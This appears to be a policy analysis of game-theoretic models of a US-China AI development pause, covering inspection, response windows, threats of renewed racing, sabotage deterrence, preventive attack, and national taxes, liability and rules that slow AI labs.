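During the pause both countries stop capability research, so the gap between them stays the same. But they keep installing chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speed grows with its square root, so a secret programme launched a year into the pause does its own research twice as fast as one launched at the start. Diffusion doesn't speed up, which is why the window shrinks by less than half:

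| Months into the pause | Response window | Cost of deterrence | Within the 1.5 limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 1.80 | No |

The window shrinks to the critical 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, monitoring could still deter a breakout, but neither country would agree to pay for it. An inspection standard that was adequate on the first day can fail even earlier. If the follower cheats at month 12 and inspectors find out ten months later, the inspectors have met a standard of detection within one year, but the follower has already been ahead for more than a month.

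Gan calculates how the date moves when one thing changes:

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |

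The date for cheaper monitoring is better than it looks, because by month 31.8 of the example's 36-month pause, too little time remains for a breakout to succeed before the scheduled restart.

Matched safety research makes a pause safer, so the pause is worth more to keep and cheating is less attractive by comparison. But the size of the effect is doubtful. In Gan's simulation, the follower's extra safety work lowers the chance of catastrophe from 2.3% to 1.6%, a cut of about a third. Gan applies that proportion to the 10% risk in the game, which lowers it by 3.2 percentage points. If the risk fell by only 0.7 points, as in the simulation, the agreement would last about one and a half months longer instead of six and a half.

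In the model, the follower's catch-up time shrinks only because compute keeps growing. If the agreement also froze each side's stock of chips, that time would stay at 12 months. Freezing chips would be a much bigger concession than halting research, since the same chips serve paying customers.

### How much depends on the assumed values

None of these dates is a forecast. Gan says that the values placed on survival and control are not based on evidence, and small changes to them change the dates. If control were worth 5 instead of 4, the same formulas would put the end of the agreement around month 14.

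The risks in the game are also milder than those in the scenario Gan built it on, where a race from the start of the pause carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. With the scenario's figures, a leader that caught the follower cheating would at first prefer to keep waiting rather than race, so its threat to restart would not be credible and no amount of monitoring would deter the follower. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race becomes survivable enough for the threat to be credible, and the agreement then holds until month 10.4. In a milder version, where a race carries a 28% risk, the threat is credible from the start, but cooperation is worth so little that the agreement lasts only until month 0.1. Greater danger therefore increases the gain from pausing but also weakens the threat that protects the pause.

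The most questionable assumption is that a follower wins its prize by passing the leader's frozen systems. In Gan's own simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day passes a leader that waits the full 36 months. But the leader then restarts with far more compute and is still first to reach the scenario's final milestone, AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If only that milestone is decisive, the follower gains nothing from its temporary lead. The time it takes to pass the leader matters if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for instance in a cyberattack or a military confrontation.

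The benefit of a pause also depends on whether the first country to finish afterwards can end the danger from the other's project. If it can, a 24-month mutual pause lowers the simulated risk from 80% to 7%. If both projects run to completion regardless, the pause lowers it only from 99% to 79%.

### Rivals that are nearly equal

In the main example, the follower relies heavily on copying. A rival that had as much compute as the leader and did all its own research would close a six-month gap in 4.4 months. Deterring that rival would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, so no agreement could start at the baseline price of monitoring, though one could at half that price.

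If the two countries are level, any secret progress immediately puts the cheater ahead, so the response window as defined so far is zero. An agreement can then work only if a breakout is harmless until it creates a decisive lead. Suppose a decisive lead takes as much research as a country could do in the first 12 months at full speed. A breakout launched a year into the pause starts with twice the research capacity and does the same work in 7.02 months.

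| Rivals | Window at the start | Window after two years | Last month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months behind, mostly copying | 12.0 months | 5.74 months | 18.9 |
| Six months behind, equal compute, no copying | 4.4 months | 1.22 months | Never |
| Level, decisive after 6 months' work | 6.0 months | 1.71 months | Never |
| Level, decisive after 12 months' work | 12.0 months | 3.86 months | 12.4 |
| Level, decisive after 18 months' work | 18.0 months | 6.52 months | 22.8 |

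The same reasoning applies to cheating by the leader. In the main example, the follower has a fixed 12 months to respond. If that window also shrinks as the leader's compute grows, and 12 months' work is decisive, the agreement ends at month 12.4.

A stronger leader doesn't necessarily make the agreement last longer. If the leader would hold 55% of control after a contested race, the follower has less to lose from being caught cheating, and the agreement ends at month 10.8.

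### What inspectors could check

In Gan's game, monitoring is a quantity that governments buy. In practice, monitoring would consist of inspections, and some things are much easier to inspect than others.

Chips are the obvious place to start verification. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips (Barnett and Scher, 2025, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*), which makes large projects fairly visible for now. Each side could declare its chips and data centres, and inspectors could check the declarations on site. They could also audit records of training runs to see whether the declared chips had been used for forbidden work.

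Undeclared chips are harder to monitor. Gan notes that, in the main example, 1.7% of the leader's compute would be enough to run the follower's own research at the same speed. If the follower used its chips as efficiently as the leader does, inspectors could account for nearly all the compute in the two countries and still miss a programme of that size.

Compute can also be located in a third country. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese organisations can rent computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A count of chips inside China would miss the ones in these data centres. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in the same report that China was ordering few American H200 chips because it was building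 its own supply. As that supply grows, inspectors will learn less from American sales records about how many chips China has.

Algorithmic progress leaves even less to inspect. A better training method lets the same chips do more, and a few researchers can carry it in their heads. If such methods kept improving during a pause and raised effective compute as fast as new chips do, the effect in Gan's model would be much like compute doubling every three months, which ends the agreement at month 10.9. Barnett and Scher list about 400 research questions on AI governance, including how governments could monitor even the compute they know about, how to protect algorithmic secrets, and what could restrain development besides compute controls. They also warn that AI projects may become less visible if training needs fewer chips.

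Gan cites a 1989 US government assessment of how to verify START, the nuclear arms treaty then under negotiation with the Soviet Union. The assessment divided the work into three steps: collecting information, judging whether a violation mattered, and having countermeasures ready in time. Gan's game skips the second step, because every finding in it is true and both sides can see that. Real inspectors would sometimes raise false alarms. If they raised one every 100 months on average, about one in six 18-month pauses would have at least one false alarm, and each false alarm could set off a race that nobody intended.

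### What an inspection gives away

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because the transparency needed to show compliance can also threaten a country's security. An inspector who learns enough to be sure that a country is keeping its promise may also learn where it is weak.

The problem is unusually direct for AI. To show that a data centre isn't training a new model, its owner may have to reveal code and training records, which may contain methods a rival would like to copy. In the simple version of the catch-up formula, if inspections doubled the rate of diffusion, the follower would catch a halted leader in 8.2 months instead of 12. An enemy could also use a list of data centres to choose targets for sabotage.

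Gan's cost of monitoring includes money and effort but not these security risks. Raising that cost can account for them. If exposure raised the cost of each unit of monitoring by 50% for one country, the shortest workable window would rise from 6.89 to about 10.3 months, and the agreement would end before month 6. Inspection methods that reveal less could therefore be as valuable as methods that detect more. For example, an inspector might confirm, without seeing the code a cluster runs, that it is not training a frontier model.

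Inspection carries different risks for the leader and the follower. The leader has more methods worth stealing, while the follower may worry more about revealing how far behind it is. Both might accept or refuse the same inspection, but for different reasons. A model that uses a single value for the drawbacks of monitoring leaves out this difference.

### Two designs for a halt

The AI Futures Project has proposed an agreement called Plan A (2026), which Gan summarises. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, favours a longer halt. Barnett and Scher, of MIRI's governance team, describe this halt and want governments to begin by building an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop AI development on demand.

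| | Plan A | MIRI's halt |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | The United States and China | International; how many countries must join is an open question |
| Start | Agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 | Off Switch first, halt when there is the political will |
| Level at which AI stops | Top human experts | Before systems that could cause extinction |
| What stops | Frontier development | Frontier development and deployment |
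| End | Restart in 2040 | When researchers can justify confidence that progress is safe, possibly after decades |
| Checks | Declared compute, chip counts, audited data centres, training only in audited clusters, transparent research | Monitoring of compute and controls on specialised chips, with methods still to be worked out |

Plan A's pause would last 60 months, far longer than any of the dates in Gan's example. Those dates don't apply directly to Plan A, because the example freezes AI at a much earlier stage, when systems can automate machine learning engineering but not the rest of science. In Gan's model, research at Plan A's level of AI runs ten times as fast for the same compute, so a secret programme could close a given gap sooner. Plan A's requirement that research be transparent would make cheating easier to notice, but it would also help the follower copy the leader's work. The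 fixed end date helps discourage cheating, since a breakout that can't succeed before the restart isn't worth starting.

MIRI's halt has no such date, so it would need checks that keep working for as long as it lasts. Controls on chips could help the checks keep working by slowing the growth in compute that shortens the time left to respond to cheating. The halt on deployment would also reduce the risk from existing systems.

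Building the Off Switch first is a sensible way to address the participation condition, because a government can agree to build it without agreeing to stop. Barnett and Scher argue that even people who doubt their warnings about extinction should want the ability to halt. But a country that expects to win the race may still refuse.

### The talks between the United States and China

The two governments have begun official talks about AI but haven't agreed to limit it. Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start the dialogue at a summit in Beijing in May 2026, according to The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*. The first session took place in September as part of trade consultations in the United States, Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. At their Washington summit later that month, the leaders agreed to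 create a channel for AI incidents and to continue the dialogue in November. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would count and what each side would have to tell the other.

Neither arrangement restricts what a country may develop, so there is no pause to break or verify. Trump ruled out a slowdown after the summit, saying the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes," according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He claimed a lead of at least a year and said a leading country doesn't open its technology to its rival.

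In Gan's model, a lead like that makes a pause easier to protect. When the follower has as much compute as the leader and there is no diffusion, an agreement can start only if the leader is at least 11.6 months ahead. The lead Trump claims would just meet that threshold. But the model also assumes that a pause preserves the leader's share of control, and Trump's remarks suggest that he expects to lose by pausing. Suppose a leader expects to hold three quarters of the control after a race but only half after a pause. Racing is then worth 1.6 to it, so it gains 0.9 from cooperating. The monitoring needed to keep the leader from cheating would cost 1.29, more than that gain, so the agreement fails on the first day.

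The November meetings didn't change this. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Bessent, before leaving for China, said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. On 19 November Xi met Trump in Shenzhen and called for closer coordination on AI safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). China had just objected to the new American chip rules.

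The meeting produced an understanding that humans should always take part in major military decisions involving AI. Bessent announced it on American television, and no written statement included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI", for "super intelligence", is Trump's name for AI). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Monitoring would be hard even with goodwill, since an outsider can't easily tell whether an officer made a decision or just approved what a machine recommended.

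Trump's position was unclear. During the same trip he said both leaders wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, but VOA quotes him telling the Asia-Pacific summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reported that Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, saw little chance of an AI arms control treaty in the foreseeable future.

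The incident channel could still put in place some of what a pause would need. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then need a shared threshold for notifying each other, and probably technical staff to run the system. A pause would need the same domestic reporting and agreement about what counts as serious. Staff who already knew their counterparts might also resolve a suspicious finding faster. In Gan's example, each month saved between a finding and the response extends the agreement by about four months.

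## Threats that enforce an agreement

Inspectors can report cheating but can't punish it. The other party has to make cheating costly, most obviously by going back to racing.

### The threat to resume racing

Suppose two states choose in every round whether to pause or advance. Both pause until one cheats, and then both race forever. The payoffs come from Gan's example: 2.5 for a mutual pause, 3.2 for a breakout and 1.0 for a race. Gan's game ends after one breakout and has no later punishment. Repeating it is a rough extension that ignores the chance of a catastrophe ending the game.

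Let $\beta$ be how much a state values the next round compared with this one, and $d$ the chance that a breakout is decisive. A cheat gets 3.2 in the first round. After that it keeps getting 3.2 if the breakout was decisive, and 1.0 if it wasn't. Averaged over all rounds, with later rounds counting for less, compliance pays when

$$2.5 \ge 3.2(1-\beta) + \beta\,[3.2d + 1.0(1-d)],$$

that is, if

$$\beta(1-d) \ge \frac{3.2-2.5}{3.2-1.0} \approx 0.32.$$

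For restraint to hold, the weight on the future multiplied by the chance that a breakout is not decisive must be at least (breakout − cooperation) / (breakout − race), where each term is the payoff from that outcome. At a weight of 0.9, restraint fails if a breakout has more than about a 65% chance of being decisive.

In most repeated dealings $d$ is close to zero. A country that breaks a trade agreement this year still has to trade next year, so the threat to respond in kind deters any country that is patient enough. Patience may not be enough in a race that one side can win for good, because a rival that has lost can't retaliate. Even a state that valued the future as much as the present would cheat here if $d$ were above 68%. The real limit is probably lower, since a state that had won for good would no longer have to pay for a race or share control. If that position were worth 5 a round,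 the value of survival and full control together in Gan's example, the limit at a weight of 0.9 would fall to 36%.

The threat fails much earlier if both states know the round in which breakouts will become decisive. They will race from that round on regardless, so cheating in the round before cannot be punished. Both can foresee this, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so the agreement fails from the start. It can survive if neither state knows when that round will come. If the weight is 0.9 and breakouts are harmless until they become decisive, the agreement holds as long as the chance of reaching that point before the next round stays below 65%.

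For the threat to work, a state must also want to carry it out. In Gan's example, restarting after the rival cheats recovers control worth 1.2 on average, against 0.8 in extra spending and risk. That assumes a 40% risk of catastrophe when both states race. If the risk were above 53%, the state that caught its rival would do better to stay paused, so the threat would not deter cheating.

### Why a cheat might expect forgiveness

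Each state gets 1.0 per round in an endless race and would get 2.5 in a new pause, so both have a reason to negotiate another pause after cheating is discovered. If they did so immediately, the cheater would have gained 0.7 and lost nothing. This renegotiation problem is worst when racing is most dangerous, because both sides are then most eager for a new deal.

A restart of fixed length is easier to believe in than an endless race, but it deters less. At a weight of 0.9, the limits are:

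| Length of the restart | Restraint fails if a breakout is decisive more often than |
|---|---|
| 1 round | 8% |
| 3 rounds | 30% |
| 5 rounds | 41% |
| 10 rounds | 54% |
| Forever | 65% |

Game theorists' standard remedy is to let the victim gain from the punishment. The cheater pauses for a round while the other state advances, and then both pause again. The victim gets 3.2 in that round, so it has no reason to skip the punishment. The cheater accepts 0.6 for one round to get back to the 2.5 from mutual pausing. This remedy works poorly for AI because the punishment is itself a breakout. If that breakout might be decisive, the cheater would probably refuse to pause, since pausing would give its rival a chance to win permanently.

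### Penalties that cost less

A one-round restart lowers the punisher's payoff as much as the cheat's, by 1.5 each. Sanctions could hurt the cheat more than the punisher. To cancel the 0.7 gained from one round of cheating, a sanction has to lower the cheat's payoff in the next round by about 0.78, if that round is again weighted at 0.9. If there is also a 10% chance that the breakout is decisive, the reduction has to be 1.64, because the sanction works only when the breakout hasn't already settled the race.

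| Penalty | Cost to the state imposing it | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Restart of fixed length | High, since its own risk of catastrophe rises | Begins as soon as its programme is running again |
| Cutting off chips | Lost sales, and a rival with more reason to make its own | Slow, since installed chips keep working |
| General trade sanctions | Lost trade across many industries | Slow, and weak if other countries keep trading |

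Cutting off chips would hurt a large project that needs new ones every year. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) write in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. That wouldn't stop a secret programme running on chips already in place, and in Gan's example 1.7% of the leader's compute is enough for such a programme. The threat also works mainly against China, because the United States can withhold advanced chips more easily than China can, and it weakens as China builds up its own supply. Washington was already restricting chips in November 2026, when there was no pause to enforce, and a penalty that a country faces anyway gives it no extra reason to comply.

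### Deterrence by sabotage

If a breakout would be decisive, the other side has to stop it before it succeeds. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a standoff called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which any state that makes an aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI has its project sabotaged by rivals. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power can destroy the other even if the other strikes first.

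Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, whereas sabotage would keep the rival's project from finishing. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, his colleague at the Center for AI Safety, point out that sabotage can therefore deter even if nobody can prove who did it.

Losing a project to sabotage may not be much of a punishment, though. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) argues that a state which halts its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so it might as well try. Suppose, using Gan's payoffs, that a sabotaged state ends up 0.6 below the 2.5 it would get from pausing, because it has wasted its development spending. Sabotage then deters only if it works at least 54% of the time. If the state wasted nothing, any chance of escaping sabotage would make the attempt worthwhile.

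Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a state determined to go ahead. It could push that state toward less dangerous methods and force it to spend resources on protection. This is a reasonable argument that the threat can slow a race, but a weaker argument that it can enforce a halt. The second claim depends on four further premises.

### Could rivals see a bid for dominance?

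Frontier AI needs data centres that cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that they are hard to hide, and Hendrycks and Khoja add that intelligence services already spy on rivals. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold doubts that this is enough to track a rival's progress. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), he argues that counting chips and buildings can miss advances in algorithms. His example is DeepSeek's R1 model, which surprised American officials in January 2025 because it needed much less money and hardware than leading American models. He also expects progress to come in spurts and to be spread across many laboratories.

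Missing a rival's bid for superintelligence could be disastrous, but so could a false alarm. A state might attack a rival that was stockpiling chips for a national cloud service because it mistook this for such a bid. Suppose a rival makes a real bid in one year out of 20, and intelligence services detect 90% of real bids but also raise an alarm in 10% of ordinary years. Only about a third of the alarms would correspond to a real bid. Each side also has a reason to attack first if it knows that the other might act on an alarm.

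Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without their proposal, and that inspections would improve visibility. They are right that rejecting the proposal wouldn't remove the danger, but this doesn't show that the threat would work before inspections exist, when a state would have to rely on spies.

In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis worries that AI systems improving themselves could reach superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put this process at months to years, and that if it were faster, states could set an earlier threshold for responding.

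### Could they stop it?

Hendrycks and Khoja think that capable states could disrupt today's AI projects, since the hardware is concentrated and security at most laboratories is poor. Protecting everything would take much time and effort, making a project less competitive. Barnett and Scher list precedents: Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear programme, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyberattacks on North Korea's. North Korea still got nuclear weapons, and none of these targets could have retaliated with a nuclear arsenal like that of the United States, Russia or China.

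Wildeford and Delaney object in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a state could rebuild what it lost to sabotage, spread its training over many sites or move it underground. *Against racing to AGI* argues that if projects became resistant to cyberattacks and other covert sabotage, only the threat of missile attack would remain, and a standoff that depended on it would be dangerously unstable.

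One reply is that states should choose to remain vulnerable, for example by keeping their compute in a few places and limiting its defenses to avoid alarming rivals. But weak security also makes models easier to steal, so a leading state would have to accept a greater risk of theft to reassure the rival most likely to steal from it.

### Would they agree where the line is?

The clearest red line Hendrycks and his co-authors propose is an "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research done entirely by AI rather than by people with AI's help. Wildeford and Delaney reply that progress toward it is gradual. A leader could advance in steps, each too small to justify an attack. Governments also regard training AI as normal business and bombing a data centre as an act of war, so a state that attacked would look like the aggressor.

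Hendrycks and Khoja don't think a red line has to be exact. No rival has taken down the American power grid, although the United States has never said precisely which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response. They expect norms to change once governments see the danger, and think small early attacks could show where the line is. The power grid comparison is only partly convincing. Everyone would recognise an attack on the grid as hostile, but a company that handed a little more of its research to AI each month might not think it had provoked anyone.

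### Would the fighting stay limited?

Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to agree on an escalation ladder, from mild interference to open attack, so that a dispute could stop at a low rung. But the state under attack also decides how far the dispute goes. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Hendrycks and Khoja cite this kind of ambiguous threat as proof that unclear lines can deter, and it would also deter China from sabotaging an American project. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war.

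Hendrycks and Khoja respond that a race to superintelligence would bring these dangers anyway, and that agreed steps and regular talks would reduce them. Rules would help if states were going to attack each other's projects regardless, but if most states would hesitate to attack, encouraging them to prepare could make war more likely.

In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney estimates a roughly 70% chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If so, he thinks it about 60% likely that China would take action that delayed American AI by at least six months, and then 60% likely that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is therefore about 25%. This is one analyst's judgment. It also includes cases in which China attacks, so the chance that the threat alone would keep the peace is lower.

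### Attacking while it is still possible

A state that expects to fall behind may attack even when both sides know everything relevant. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, because the rising state can't commit to treating its rival well once it no longer has to. Gan cites Robert Powell's 2006 work on shifting power and a model by Michelle Garfinkel and Stergios Skaperdas in which fighting breaks out without any misunderstanding, because an advantage won today carries over into the future.

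Suppose A and B split benefits worth 1 in every round. A will have superintelligence by the next round, and could then leave B with only 0.1. By attacking now, B can secure 0.4 a round on average, after counting the costs of war. With a weight of 0.9 on the future, attacking is worth 4 in total. Even if A offered B everything this round, peace would be worth only

$$1 + \frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{1-0.9} = 1.9,$$

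so B attacks. Both would prefer a permanent split of 0.5 each, but B has no reason to believe that A would keep to it. Peace is possible only if B expects to keep at least a third of the benefits after A has pulled ahead.

Delaney considers ways for a leader to make its promises believable, such as designing its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments. He doubts that a leader would accept such limits, but notes that even a dominant state might not find it worthwhile to crush a rival. James Fearon argues, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, that nuclear deterrence would survive superintelligence. If so, the follower has less to fear, and less reason to attack as long as it believes that deterrence will hold. Hendrycks and Khoja accept, however, that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might choose outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or copying its rivals.

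Protecting AI projects would also reduce the motive to attack, because an attack would achieve less. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry resilient for this reason. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint. Protection conflicts with deterrence by sabotage, which needs projects to stay vulnerable. Building it is also risky, because a rival may attack while it still can.

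A pause removes the motive for a preventive attack if it stops the shift in power and the follower expects this to last. If the pause only delays the shift, the follower can wait and attack just before the restart. In the example above, B would accept 0.5 a round during the pause and still attack at the end. If B would no longer be able to attack by the end of the pause, it would attack at the start unless the pause would last at least 14 rounds.

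A fixed end date discourages secret breakouts that would take too long to succeed, but it also lets the follower predict when the leader will pull away again. In Gan's simulation, the leader reaches the final milestone less than four months after a 36-month pause ends, even if the follower has been cheating since the first day. A follower that foresaw this would want to know before the restart what share of the benefits it would get and what would stop the leader from taking that share back.

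## Taxes, prizes and rules for developers in one country

Rival states have to punish cheating themselves, but a government can change the payoffs of every developer in its country at once. If it taxes fast development or limits research, companies don't have to trust each other to slow down. The participation condition also matters less, because a company can't stay out unless it moves abroad. The government still has to make compliance worthwhile, and it usually knows less about the danger than the companies do.

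### A charge equal to the harm

Suppose three companies can each bring their next system forward by several months. Each month brought forward adds one percentage point to the chance of a disaster that would cost each company $100 billion and the public $300 billion. The expected cost of a month's haste is therefore $1 billion to the company itself and $5 billion to everyone else. The company's gain shrinks with each further month (all amounts are in billions of dollars):

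| Month brought forward | Company's gain | Gain minus its own risk | Gain minus everyone's risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 9 | 4 |
| Second | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Third | 5.5 | 4.5 | −0.5 |
| Fourth | 3 | 2 | −3 |
| Fifth | 2 | 1 | −4 |
| Sixth | 0.5 | −0.5 | −5.5 |

Without a charge, the company hurries by five months, although only the first two are worthwhile once harm to others is counted. If the government charges 5 per month, equal to that harm, the company faces the figures in the last column and stops at two. Economists call this charge a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou. If the government underestimates the harm and charges 2.5, the company hurries by three months.

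The company may also underestimate the danger. If it sees no risk in its work, it ignores its own expected loss of 1 and takes the third month even with the correct charge. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites a 2023 result by Guerreiro and colleagues that taxes fall short when developers disagree about risk.

Some of the gain from speed may also be business taken from rivals. If that accounts for 3 of each month's gain, the harm to others is 8, and a charge of 8 makes only the first month worthwhile. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, this second kind of harm matters a great deal. Three labs race from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab counts only a third of the risk it adds to the industry, and arriving early improves its chance of winning a commercial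 prize. The model gives these results when a lab has to count more of the harm:

| Risk each lab counts | Reward for arriving early | Compute for capability research | Time taken | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A third of what it adds | Yes | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| All of what it adds | Yes | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| A third of what it adds | No | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| All of what it adds | No | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

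A charge for the added risk would move the labs from the first row to the second. The charge would also have to cover the business they take from each other to move them to the last row. Even then, it would leave out harm to the public, because the model includes only the labs' own losses.

These numbers describe a scenario. The 75% risk at full speed is a judgment by the AI Futures Project, and Gan chose the strength of the contest so that racing labs would spend half their compute on research. If full speed carries a 25% risk instead, charging for risk slows the labs more than removing the prize does. Labs spend 3.1% of their compute on research when charged for risk and 5.2% when the prize is removed.

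### Why liability is not enough

Liability could in principle replace the charge. If a company had to compensate everyone else for the $500 billion they would lose in a disaster, each month of haste would again add $5 billion to its expected costs. The government wouldn't need to know the risk in advance, since the company would use its own estimate.

But a company can't pay more than it owns. A company with $50 billion in assets faces an expected payment of only 0.5 per month and still hurries by five months. If the disaster destroys the company or the courts, liability adds nothing. Compulsory insurance would collect the money in advance, but the same disaster could ruin an insurer that covered the whole industry.

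Charging extra damages for smaller accidents would partly solve this problem. Suppose each month of haste also adds ten percentage points to the chance of an accident that the company would survive. Extra damages of $50 billion for such an accident would restore the missing incentive of $5 billion per month, and the company could barely afford them. This works only if the precautions that prevent small accidents also prevent disasters. Otherwise, a company could fix the visible faults and leave the worst danger in place.

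### Compute prices and subsidies

A government can't easily charge developers for each month they save by rushing, because it doesn't know when their systems would otherwise have arrived. It can tax chips or computing time instead. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen and colleagues, 2023) studies compute prices and safety subsidies in a race where developers divide the compute they buy between safety and performance.

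A tax on all compute makes safety work more expensive too. If a company spends 90 on compute for capability research and 10 on compute for safety research, a 25% tax means the same money buys only 72 for capability and 8 for safety. The public is safer only if slower progress helps more than the lost safety work hurts. A tax on capability research alone avoids that problem, but inspectors have to tell the two kinds of research apart.

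A safety subsidy can also fund faster capability work. If a company spends 10 on safety compute, the government pays half, and the company does no more safety work than before, it saves 5 that it can spend on capability. The subsidy should therefore cover only additional safety work.

More safety work can make a race faster, because it makes speed less dangerous. In the three-lab model, raising every lab's safety share from 5% to 25% of compute leads the labs to raise capability research from 50% to 75%. The risk falls from 75% to 54%, but it would have fallen to about 46% if capability research had stayed at 50%.

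The compute for safety also has to come from either customers or capability research. Taking it from customers leaves development dates unchanged, while taking it from capability research delays better models. Gan finds that taking it from research results in a smaller loss of services if customers would get less than 63.5% of compute once development is complete. One lab's 2026 accounts show that at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. On those figures, some of the compute for safety should come from research, even if customers could later use all the compute that research frees.

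### Prizes and the number of competitors

Governments increase the reward for speed when they promise a large contract to the first company with a new capability. They can reduce it by dividing contracts among several suppliers or taxing the leader's extra profits. In the three-lab model, halving the prize's share of the industry's value cuts the risk from 75% to 49%. Halving the outcome's sensitivity to arrival dates has almost the same effect.

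A public prize for safety need not speed up the race if it goes to every company that meets a safety standard, with no bonus for being early. A prize that goes only to the first company to pass creates another race.

The risk of catastrophe from a race also depends on the number of labs. It is 53% with two labs, 75% with three, and 81% with four or five. Each extra lab gives the others another rival to take business from, and each lab then takes into account a smaller fraction of the industry's risk. Extra firms also encourage speed in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, where all firms share a fixed pool of resources instead of bringing their own compute. Both results are evidence against breaking up AI companies for safety. They support mergers less strongly, because neither comparison includes the danger of concentrating power in one company.

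### Six rules for slowing development

A government can limit what developers do instead of changing prices. Gan (2026) compares six rules for a single lab over the same 18 months in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. At full speed, the lab uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety and 45% for customers. Gan sets five of the rules so that no level of capability arrives more than about 12 months late. The sixth, a safety floor, causes no delay.

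| Rule | What inspectors must measure | Risk (75% at full speed) | Risk if safety research is a quarter as productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute floors: minimum shares for customers and safety, leaving 7.7% for capability research | How the lab uses its compute, and the safety research it publishes | 16% | 60% |
| Pause with safety: research compute moves to safety | That capability research has stopped and the safety work is real | 20% | 54% |
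| Safety floor: more safety compute, taken from customers | The same as for compute floors | 46% | 68% |
| Pause with all compute for customers | That no compute trains or improves models | 63% | 69% |
| Risk ceiling: the lab slows down when the monthly hazard reaches a limit | The hazard itself, as outside assessors judge it | 65% | Over 99% |
| Research-model lag: the lab may use only older models for its own research | Which model the researchers use | 68% | 87% |

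The best-performing rules move compute into safety research early, so that what is learned protects every later model. The ceiling and the lag slow development mainly near the end, when the models are already dangerous, so if safety research achieves little, the extra months mostly prolong the danger. The risk at full speed is still 75% in the last column because Gan rescales the hazard.

A ceiling also allows more risk than it seems to. The scenario's ceiling limits the hazard to 4.92% a month, or about 1.6% for each of three companies. A lab that stayed at the limit for 30 months would have a 77% chance of causing a catastrophe.

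Because the other rules fix the dates, the risk under them depends on how well safety research works. Under a ceiling, which fixes the monthly hazard, the delay depends on it instead. If safety research is half as productive as Gan assumes, the original ceiling causes a 25-month delay, and if it is a quarter as productive, the delay is 52 months.

A government that promises both a ceiling and a 12-month limit on delay may therefore have to break one of those promises. Without any safety knowledge, the final model in the scenario would be about 57 times too dangerous, so safety research has to halve its hazard 5.8 times. If all compute goes to safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, for a total of about 17 months. The deadline allows 30 months, so no policy can keep both promises if safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed.

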